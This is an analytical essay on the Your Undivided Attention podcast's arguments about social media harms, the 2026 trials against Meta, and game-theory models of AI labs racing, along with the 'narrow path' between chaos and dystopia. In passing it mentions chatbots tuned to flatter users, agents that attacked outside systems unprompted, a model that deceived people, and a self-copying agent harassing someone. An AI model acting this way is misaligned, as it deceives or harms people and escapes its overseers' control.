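# The Your Undivided Attention podcast on AI races and the "narrow path"

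## The podcast and its earlier argument about social media

*Your Undivided Attention* is a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) about what new technologies do to people and societies. It has run since 2019, with a new episode every other Thursday. CHT is an American non-profit that Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded in 2018. The regular hosts are Harris, a former Google design ethicist who became widely known through the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and Raskin, an interface designer. Daniel Barcay, CHT's executive director, sometimes joins them, as in the episode from the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos.

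Listeners need no technical background, and the guests are mostly academics, writers and people who work on technology policy. The hosts also want to reach people with power, and first gave one of their early AI episodes as a talk to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Their argument about AI grew out of an older one about social media, and much of its credibility depends on the older argument having been right.

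### The argument about attention

Instagram and YouTube are free for most users and earn money from advertising, so their revenue depends on how much time and attention users give them. Harris calls this an engagement-based business model. Designers test versions of a feature on different groups of users and choose the one that keeps people using the product longest. The tests do not measure whether the extra time benefits users, so nobody has to consider it. A company that drops such a feature for ethical reasons can expect to lose some users, and the advertising revenue they bring, to rivals that keep it. On this account, compulsive use and distraction result from design choices that increase revenue, even if nobody intended them.

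Infinite scroll is the hosts' best example, partly because Raskin designed it. Readers used to have to click at the bottom of a page of results to see the next one, which gave them a chance to stop. With infinite scroll, the next items load before the reader gets there, so the page never ends. Raskin devised it in 2006 to save people a click, but it turned out to be very useful to companies that sell attention.

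Raskin told this story to a New Mexico jury in February 2026, in the state's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*, reports that Raskin understood the psychology of the feature and still could not stop using it, though the testimony mostly avoided the word "addiction". Salvatore (2026), in *'Lifetimes Wasted' From Scrolling Tech, Meta's NM Jury Hears*, reports that Raskin told the jurors the same inventions can serve good or ill. In his story, a convenience became a problem once a company's income depended on people not stopping, which is close to the podcast's whole argument about social media.

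In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) turns this into a general way of thinking about technology. The "possible" is what a technology could do, which for social media meant giving everyone a voice and connecting people. The "probable" is what its incentives make likely, and Harris says it was already obvious in 2017 that maximising engagement would reward doom-scrolling, addiction and political division. This seems a sound way to think, but it is a looser forecasting method than it looks, because incentives indicate the direction of an effect but very little about its size. A company that wants people's time is also rewarded for making something they enjoy. And plenty of people were already complaining about these effects by 2017, so predicting them was not a hard test of the method.

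The argument is also in tension with itself. Harris insists the harms were never inevitable, since they came from specific choices that "we" could have made differently. But if a company that holds back loses users, no single company had much choice. Both claims can be true only if "we" means legislators, courts or the industry acting together.

### The 2026 verdicts

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial. Good Morning America (2026) reported that the jurors split ten to two on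 every question.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the apps' design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The jurors had to find only that the apps were a "substantial factor" in her illness, a much lower bar than sole cause. The defence pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that YouTube planned to do the same.

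The New Mexico jury had reached its verdict one day before the Los Angeles one, and on a different question. It found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, including the danger from child predators, and it set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. A judge then decided the second phase of the case. In August, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), the judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay for treatment and prevention. The order also caps use by under-18s at 90 hours a month, restricts AI chatbots and requires warnings, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) sets out. (The $25 billion judgment that New Mexico won in October is a separate matter. Hendricks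 (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, describes a case about misleading Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and hate speech.)

These sums are small compared with Meta's profit. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts that profit at about $60 billion for 2025 and notes that investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million in New Mexico. The New Mexico sum equals about six days of profit, and Meta's share of the Los Angeles award equals less than forty minutes.

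Meta agreed to a larger payment in late August, when it ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, by settling with 52 attorneys general from states and territories. The maximum payment comes to three or four months of Meta's profit. *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the deal includes an independent auditor. Under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026). The default matters because people may not turn on a limit themselves. A week earlier Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had testified that the company's optional safety settings were "designed to fail" because most people never turn them on. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) quotes him comparing them to an air bag that the driver has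 to switch on for every trip.

Holt (2026), in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, reports that when Meta settled, it called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits for teenagers too. The appeal fits CHT's account of competition, since a company that expected to lose teenagers to its rivals would want them to adopt the same limits. It would also make sense if Meta simply wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

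I think we can learn less about incentives from the verdicts than the hosts might like, but rather more from the documents that came out at trial.

 

One Meta document advised bringing children in as "tweens" to win with teens. Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The documents show Meta measuring how well it retained children and comparing itself with its rivals, which is the mechanism the hosts describe.

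The Los Angeles jurors had a narrower question to decide, which was whether two companies had been negligent towards one user. They did not have to consider what Meta would have built if it sold subscriptions, or whether a more careful Meta would have lost its users to TikTok. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years before it carried advertising, so at least one of the features at issue does not depend on an advertising business. A negligence verdict is also a finding of fault, which CHT considers the lesser part of the problem. More verdicts may be slow to come. In November, Snap followed Meta, Alphabet and TikTok in settling another test case before trial, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

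### The evidence on mental health

Harris told the TED audience that today's young people are the most anxious and depressed generation "of our lifetime", but gave no figures. In the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of US high-school students reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 40% in 2023. Social media spread over the same years, but so did other things, so the useful studies are those that can separate their effects.

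*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) studied Facebook's spread from one American college to the next, starting in 2004. When Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect usually estimated for losing a job. Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which they paid adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.041.

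On the sceptical side, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from zero.

Nearly everyone in this dispute finds a small average effect, but they disagree about what a small effect means. If distress follows a bell curve and students' threshold for reporting it didn't change, a rise from 28% to 40% is a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. Effects of 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations would then account for between an eighth and a quarter of the rise. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it applies results from adults and college students to schoolchildren.

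The true figure could well be larger, because an experiment that takes one person off Instagram leaves that person's friends on it and doesn't measure what happens when a whole school moves its social life online. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, yet would pay about $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked the Los Angeles jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. One answer is that everyone they know is using it.

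The college study complicates CHT's argument, though. Facebook had no News Feed or infinite scroll in 2004 and 2005, and the researchers trace the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Some of the damage may therefore come from making a peer group constantly visible, and would remain even if a company removed every feature that lawyers attacked in Los Angeles. Social media probably contributed to the decline, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause, and there is even less evidence about how much of its contribution came from the business model.

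### From attention to intimacy

Harris and Raskin applied the argument to AI in March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because machine-learning systems were already choosing what each person saw in a feed. They say humanity lost. The "second contact" is with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they expect humanity to repeat its mistakes for the same reason, which they condense into three rules about new technology and the races it starts.

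Social media companies compete for users' time, but in this second round AI companies can compete to make the friend-like chatbot that a person confides in. The hosts call this a race for intimacy. Someone who has spent months telling one chatbot about a divorce has a reason to return to it that a feed couldn't provide. In a later episode, the education philosopher Zak Stein describes an "attachment economy" that exploits people's need for attachment for profit, and parents have since taken chatbot companies to court. There is also some evidence that companies have tuned chatbots to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

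Many AI products, however, make money from subscriptions or from businesses that pay for what they use. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who talks to a chatbot all night uses more computing power but brings in no extra revenue, so the company benefits from renewals rather than from time spent. Attachment may lead people to renew, but so does usefulness, and we can't tell from the evidence on advertising-funded feeds which will matter more. The difference between the two kinds of business could also shrink, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

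## How competition is said to make AI unsafe

Center for Humane Technology published three rules about technology with *The AI Dilemma* in March 2023. The first is that whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibility, the second is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates. Harris and Raskin illustrate the first rule with privacy, which needed no legal protection until mass-produced cameras came onto the market. Their argument about AI rests on the other two rules, and they add that no single player can stop such a race.

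The rule that races without coordination end in tragedy is hard to disprove as it stands, because a defender can find some treaty or law to call coordination in any race that ended well. It needs an explanation of why competitors would continue towards a danger they can all see. The podcast takes its explanation from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

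### From the prize to the shortcut

The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Harris argues that better general intelligence would speed up every science at once, whereas better rockets do nothing for biotechnology. He says whoever built AGI first could therefore gain military, scientific and economic advantages together. AI also helps to build better AI, while nuclear weapons, as the hosts put it in 2023, don't make stronger nuclear weapons. If a lead grows by itself in this way, a lab a few months behind may never catch up.

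Suppose a lab has finished training a model and its safety staff ask for three more months of testing. The lab alone would be hurt by the delay, losing users and some of its lead. Most of the benefit would go to other people, since a disaster that the tests would have prevented could have hurt anyone. So the lab tests for less time than it would if it had no rivals, or it releases the model and learns about the problems from the public. Labs still have good commercial reasons to test for errors that would lose them customers, such as giving a bank wrong figures. They have much less reason to test for harms that are rare or that fall on people who aren't customers.

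In 2023, the hosts' example of early release was Snapchat, which had put a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology at the top of young users' lists of friends. One host posed as a 13-year-old and told the chatbot about a romantic trip with someone 18 years older, and it replied with encouragement. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI itself had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. It had spent six months testing GPT-4. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

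Harris also told the TED audience that OpenAI openly says it will not hold back dangerous capabilities if other labs show no restraint. That overstates the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI published that version six days after the talk, so Harris may have had an earlier statement in mind, or may have added the line when editing the text. The clause still supports the broader point about competition, because it makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its competitors do.

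### The logic with two labs

In a simple example, two labs each choose whether to race or to hold back until they have tested properly. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both skimp on safety.

A lab does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, the lab gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because a lab that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. When many players are stuck in the same way, people in this field call it a multipolar trap. In a 2025 interview with the economist Sam Hammond, Raskin says that to get out, the fear of everyone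 losing has to become greater than the fear of "me losing to you".

### Whether seeing the danger is enough

Harris similarly claimed in the TED talk that if everyone knows that everyone knows the current path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate. The hosts return to this claim in Center for Humane Technology's *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), an episode with S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who has written a critical book on game theory. Their example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched. In StationLM's transcript of the episode (2026), the hosts say that the film made the value of defecting "negative infinity", and so made cooperation rational, and that a clear enough view of AI could do the same.

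However, whether a worse disaster makes restraint rational depends largely on who has to race for the disaster to happen. The table gives one lab's payoff in each situation.

| Game | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | −100 | The opposite of the rival |
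| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | The same as the rival |
| Any racing ruins both | 3 | −100 | −100 | −100 | Hold back, which is never worse |

If only mutual racing is ruinous, the labs are in a game of chicken. A lab now wants to hold back if its rival races, but racing alone still has a payoff of 5. With these numbers, racing is the better choice only if the lab is more than 98% sure that its rival will hold back. But each lab can gain by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, and this threat works better the more the other lab fears mutual racing. Both labs can therefore compete to look reckless even if they fully understand the danger.

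In a stag hunt, the danger comes from the technology itself, so a lab that races alone also risks losing control of what it builds, and its payoff falls from 5 to 2. Each lab now prefers to hold back as long as the other does. It will hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so common knowledge helps here. Mutual racing is still stable, though, because a lab that expects its rival to race would rather race too.

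*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out how large the danger must be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that races alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, where W is the value of winning with a controllable AI, D is the harm from a catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner loses control. Racing alone is therefore better than neither side building only if q is below W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But once the rival is racing, joining in is better at any q below 100%, because the catastrophe threatens a lab that stays out just as much.

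The threshold makes it important to know what people in the field believe. In the 2023 talk, the hosts said that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction through loss of control over AI at 10% or more. The figure comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, but only 162 people answered this question, and half of them gave 10% or more. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction. When the group surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The hosts chose a figure near the top of that range and simplified what it measured, but the later survey still gives the concern fairly solid support.

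Some of the people who decide when to release models have given estimates similar to the researchers'. Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. They may still race because they doubt that their rivals would hold back. Or each may think the danger is smaller if his own company wins, which is more awkward for Harris. Suppose someone considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and puts the risk at 20% if a rival builds AGI but 5% if his own lab does. He is still in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing looks attractive at 5%. Competitors can therefore all agree that the race is insane while each thinks his best option is to try to win it.

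A single lab that puts the danger at 1% can also undermine restraint among the others. It will race whatever they do, and because they know this, they have reason to race as well. Knowing each other's beliefs isn't enough for rivals to hold back if they can't see each other's work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a rising safety threshold. In the model, the firms race endlessly when risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

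If any racing at all ruins both labs, holding back is never worse than racing. "Negative infinity" seems to describe this case, but it requires disaster to be nearly certain. If the racers have even a small chance of surviving and winning, a lab whose rival is already racing has a reason to race too.

*The Day After* supports the hosts' argument less well than they suggest. The film showed what happens when countries fire nuclear weapons, which both sides already had strong reasons not to do. Building the weapons was a separate choice, and both sides kept doing it. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", but also that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent. American missiles began arriving in West Germany in the week of the broadcast, and the treaty that removed them came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The film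 may have helped change Reagan's mind, but its effect was slow and he needed a willing partner. If the main danger with AGI is losing control, building it may be enough to cause disaster, without a separate decision to use it.

The hosts are also too hard on game theory. The Center for Humane Technology's episode page describes it as holding that "cooperation and virtue are irrational". A reader who commented on the Center's *The World That Game Theory Built* rightly objected that game theory also measures the gains from cooperation and explains why people fail to secure them. If the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced, holding back is rational for any lab that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This standard result in game theory gives little comfort about AGI, where the winner may end the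 game.

Amadae suggests that people ask themselves whether they would cooperate if the other person had already done so. This advice is consistent with game theory, in which a player who cares only about the payoffs would then cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae reports that Finnish students tend to cooperate in classroom versions of the dilemma. They may well care about more than the stated payoffs, which the theory also allows.

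### Evidence that competition weakens safety

The closest academic counterpart to the hosts' argument is a working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They assume that being first to AGI is enormously valuable and that an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

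*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Investors normally do well to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But if the mistake would hurt the loser of a race as much as the winner, its cost no longer affects the choice between racing and waiting, so investors race for fear of coming second.

These models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, including the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources. But some safety work makes products better and would happen anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the value of coming first, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even the racer's own interest.

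The actions of a leading competitor that wants to slow down give more direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that accepts much of the podcast's diagnosis. Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to. Anthropic committed itself, alone, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but the essay left limits on the rate of progress to agreement among companies and governments.

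That is roughly how a company in a prisoner's dilemma would divide the work, doing the cheaper part by itself and waiting for its rivals before doing the part that could cost it the lead. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reads the companies' position in the same way. Martin, a former US Treasury official, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to keep going, and AI stocks fell in the week of the essay. (Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.)

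The same behaviour would also suit a company that was simply ahead of its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for market share and investment is likely to produce bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning. An industry-wide slowdown could help a leader keep its place. In the Chicago researchers' model, self-interest can be less cynical, because every firm can gain from rules that relieve the pressure to cut safety.

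Competition can sometimes make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If so, a careful lab gets more than 0 when its rivals race, because it attracts better staff. Amodei is not a neutral source, but companies do compete for researchers, and many researchers care about safety. This effect should be strongest for practices that outsiders can see and that don't take much time.

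### Incentives and the people who respond to them

Talk of incentives can sound like an excuse. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) complains that AI chief executives present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger somebody else should prevent. Barrett argues that if Amodei believes the industry must slow down, he should slow the building, testing and release of Anthropic's own products.

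The hosts would answer that a lab that holds back alone gets 0 and the race goes on without it. But this treats speed as a yes-or-no choice. In the Chicago model, firms choose how fast to go, and if one firm can convince its rivals that it has committed to more caution, they slow down too. The effect may be small in practice, but it means the hosts go too far if they take "no single player can stop the race" to mean that no single player can make it safer.

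Hammond puts even more weight on individuals. In the 2025 interview he doubts there is much market demand for a single superhuman intelligence, as opposed to tools that do office work. He says that whether anyone builds one depends on the chief executives of a handful of companies "with a kind of glint in their eye". Barcay, who was co-hosting, called this an important point. It is also difficult for the podcast, because the payoff of 5 for racing alone is partly a belief about what AGI would bring, and these executives have done much to spread it.

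In the January 2026 episode, the hosts include character in their explanation by arguing that ruthless competition selects for certain traits. They say that people who are narcissistic or lack empathy do better in such competition, while those who dislike it burn out or leave. They offer no evidence about AI executives in particular. Even if the claim is true and explains how people reach the top, those people are still responsible for what they do there.

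The history of the companies supports Barrett on one point. Sam Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and the two helped found OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. None of these founders was yet running a lab that would fail if it slowed down. They chose to enter, and according to the Chicago researchers, each new entrant makes the race more dangerous. Incentives explain why it is hard to slow down now much better than they explain why so many people who feared the race joined it.

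### Whether China is in the same race

American executives and politicians often name China as the rival that will not hold back. Amodei calls for a slower pace but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In 2023 the hosts replied that careless deployment would weaken the United States, and that slower American releases would slow China too, because Chinese developers followed American ones and their government distrusted chatbots it couldn't control. Part of that answer became less convincing when Chinese companies began offering chatbots to the public within months, and when DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025 that anyone could download.

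The podcast asked whether the two countries want the same thing in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, a December 2025 episode with Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan, who both study Chinese technology policy. Hammond had already told the hosts that China was racing to build automated factories, not what he called an "AI sky god". The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 fits this account, as it aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. But DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and the Chinese government could change its priorities if AGI looked close.

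*Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports the economist Jason Furman's view that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is a problem the United States and China share. If so, the reward for racing while the other country holds back is lower than talk of a race usually implies, and the two governments may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would still have to believe that the other sees it that way. If the American government is convinced that China is sprinting towards AGI, it has a reason to sprint too, which gives China a reason to sprint even if it wasn't already doing so.

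## The "narrow path" between chaos and dystopia

Even if companies and governments slowed the race, they would still have to decide who may use the AI they build. Harris took up that question at TED in Vancouver on 9 April 2025, eight years after his TED talk warning about social media. In the published text, he describes a graph with two axes. The horizontal axis, "Let It Rip", shows AI's power spreading to individuals, businesses and poorer countries. The vertical axis, "Lock It Down", shows that power concentrating in states or very rich companies.

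Let It Rip means publishing models openly, deregulating, and spreading AI throughout society as fast as possible. Every laboratory benefits, a 16-year-old can download the latest model, and a developing country can have one trained on its own language. But nothing holds these users accountable, so Harris expects what he calls chaos, with a flood of deepfakes and fraud, more hacking of infrastructure, and dangerous new uses of biology.

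Lock It Down means heavy regulation that lets only a few trusted organisations run powerful AI, much as governments treat defence contractors and dangerous biology labs. Harris thinks this probably leads to dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth and states that watch everyone. He asks whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anybody else. (By 2026, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin had raised the figure to a billion.)

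Harris complains that people who favour either direction avoid talking about where it leads. His alternative is "something like a narrow path", on which society matches AI's power with responsibility at every level. He spends much less of the talk on this path than on the dangers on either side.

### Where the idea came from

The podcast had described a choice between two bad futures four years earlier. Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021) summarises an episode with a friend and mentor of Harris who helped found the Consilience Project, a publisher of social theory. Schmachtenberger argued that societies were drifting towards two "attractors", or states that a system tends to settle into. These were oppression, as in China's digital authoritarianism, and chaos, by which he meant Western governments failing to keep markets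 in check. He wanted a third attractor, an educated public that could manage catastrophic risks while avoiding both oppression and chaos.

The meaning of "chaos" has changed since 2021, when it would have included a few lightly regulated companies growing too powerful for governments. The TED talk treats that as dystopia instead. Schmachtenberger came closer to the TED talk's version in The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), where technology keeps increasing people's capacity to destroy things and authoritarian control is a response to the breakdown.

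In the podcast's June 2025 interview with Sam Hammond, Raskin says that Harris's talk also borrowed from one of Hammond's. Hammond traces the idea of a narrow path to *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society strong enough to control that state. A country stays in the corridor only while both grow stronger together, and it slides towards despotism or disorder if one gets too far ahead.

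Acemoglu and Robinson's graph also has two axes, but they measure things a free country needs more of, while Harris's measure where a dangerous power ends up. The book's advice to strengthen both sides is therefore hard to apply to his graph. Giving more AI to both the public and the state could produce both of the results he fears. Hammond stays closer to the book, saying AI will strengthen both sides whether or not anyone plans it, by helping security agencies collect data in bulk and by giving individuals abilities that once belonged to spies.

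Harris's path is also easy to confuse with *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. ControlAI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while they set up international oversight. Its main concern is humans losing control of AI, whereas chaos and dystopia both come from AI that people control.

### X-ray glasses

Hammond's best-known illustration first appeared in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Suppose everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and that also work on old photographs. Someone might spot a lump on a friend's thyroid and save the friend's life. But people built their homes and chose their clothes for a world in which others see only visible light, so privacy disappears without anyone breaking into anything.

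A general promise not to peek wouldn't last, because each person gains by peeking whatever the others do. If everyone keeps the glasses, Barcay says in the interview, thieves could see which buildings are unlocked and when the owners are out. Most people would never use them for burglary, but a few who did would be enough to cause harm.

If the government confiscates the glasses and keeps some for itself, the police can search every home from the street. Finding hidden pairs requires even more searching. Citizens who suspect officials of abusing the glasses cannot watch those officials in return.

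Society could also change its norms so that people get used to nudity and to having no secrets. This would need no police, and being seen would hurt less. But it wouldn't stop burglars or protect a woman hiding from a violent former husband. Barcay wants a path that avoids all three results.

Hammond also considered a response that Barcay passes over, in which people line their walls with copper and wear leaded underwear. Barcay treats adaptation as throwing out the old social norms, but someone who shields a bedroom is trying to keep them. Shielding also works equally well against burglars and police officers, so nobody has to decide which to trust. It costs money and protects people poorly in the street, and a government might ban it. Still, Hammond wrote in 2023 that faster progress on defensive AI may be the best hope of making this kind of response the easy one.

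### Getting both at once

The talk treats Let It Rip and Lock It Down as opposites, but a society can be high on both axes of the graph. The world of 2026 looks more like that combination, with AI's power both widespread and concentrated. Raskin's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved very good at finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 40 companies so they could start repairing their systems before hackers had anything similar. Raskin thinks this was reasonable, but objects that private companies had the model while European governments did not.

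Weaker models spread anyway. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. So a hospital can face hackers using publicly available models while a handful of companies control much stronger ones.

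Let It Rip also combines policies that can have opposite effects. Publishing a model spreads power, but deregulation can help the largest companies grow. On The Great Simplification (2026), another podcast, Harris describes employers firing their staff and paying five or six AI companies to do the work. That would concentrate wealth enormously without any government restricting AI. In the opposite corner of the graph, neither the public nor the powerful have very advanced AI. ControlAI's plan belongs roughly there, and the talk doesn't cover it.

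In the Hammond interview, Raskin says that chaos makes dystopia more likely. Hammond's essay gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. The United States responded with the Patriot Act, new surveillance and much stricter airport security, and these measures outlasted the fear that produced them. Hammond considers the response excessive, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. People who want to publish every model because they distrust governments should take this precedent seriously, since one terrible attack could give governments public support for much harsher controls.

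But disasters don't always have this effect. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage in the internet's early years, and that the lasting response was better software and faster repairs. People probably accept surveillance more readily when they are afraid for their lives and can't see another way to protect themselves.

Hammond also expects disorder that involves no criminals. If everyone has an AI lawyer, people can sue each other constantly, and courts that still use human stenographers will fall far behind. Drug regulators could also fall behind if AI speeds up discovery while the law still requires the same slow trials. Hammond thinks private services may then replace parts of the state, as Uber displaced taxi commissions. Each person who files a lawsuit may be behaving responsibly, so it's hard to see what more responsibility for AI users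 would fix.

He says that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable and that the question is how to limit it. Raskin goes further, saying AI makes total surveillance inevitable because Wi-Fi signals can already reveal people behind walls and future phone networks may be able to read a heartbeat. This is hard to reconcile with Harris's warning in the TED talk that calling something inevitable helps to bring it about. It also doesn't follow that governments will know whatever sensors can detect, since a law can forbid a phone company to store the data or hand it over.

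### AI that nobody controls

Harris admits in the talk that the whole picture assumes AI's power is controllable, and then argues that at present it isn't. This concession matters more than its place in the talk suggests, because both dangers involve AI that obeys its user: a fraudster needs AI that will write the scam, and a dictator needs AI that will watch the right people. If a system pursues its own aims, even the most responsible owner may be unable to stop it. Having fewer developers would make them easier to supervise, but supervision wouldn't help if none of them knew how to control the AI. Loss of control is therefore a third danger, which a society could face anywhere on the graph.

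Hammond thinks the hosts exaggerate the risk of losing control of AI. He told them that the most powerful language models of 2025 were much easier to control than those of two or three years before. Raskin replied that o3, an OpenAI model, deceived people more than earlier models had. Hammond didn't think such problems were insurmountable, and said that basic limits on what an AI can access would help a lot even if nobody fully understood its inner workings. He expects some rogue AIs, perhaps one that shuts down a pipeline, but worries more about obedient ones. In his example, a man sets an AI agent on his former girlfriend, and the agent, perfectly aligned with him, copies itself and harasses her without end.

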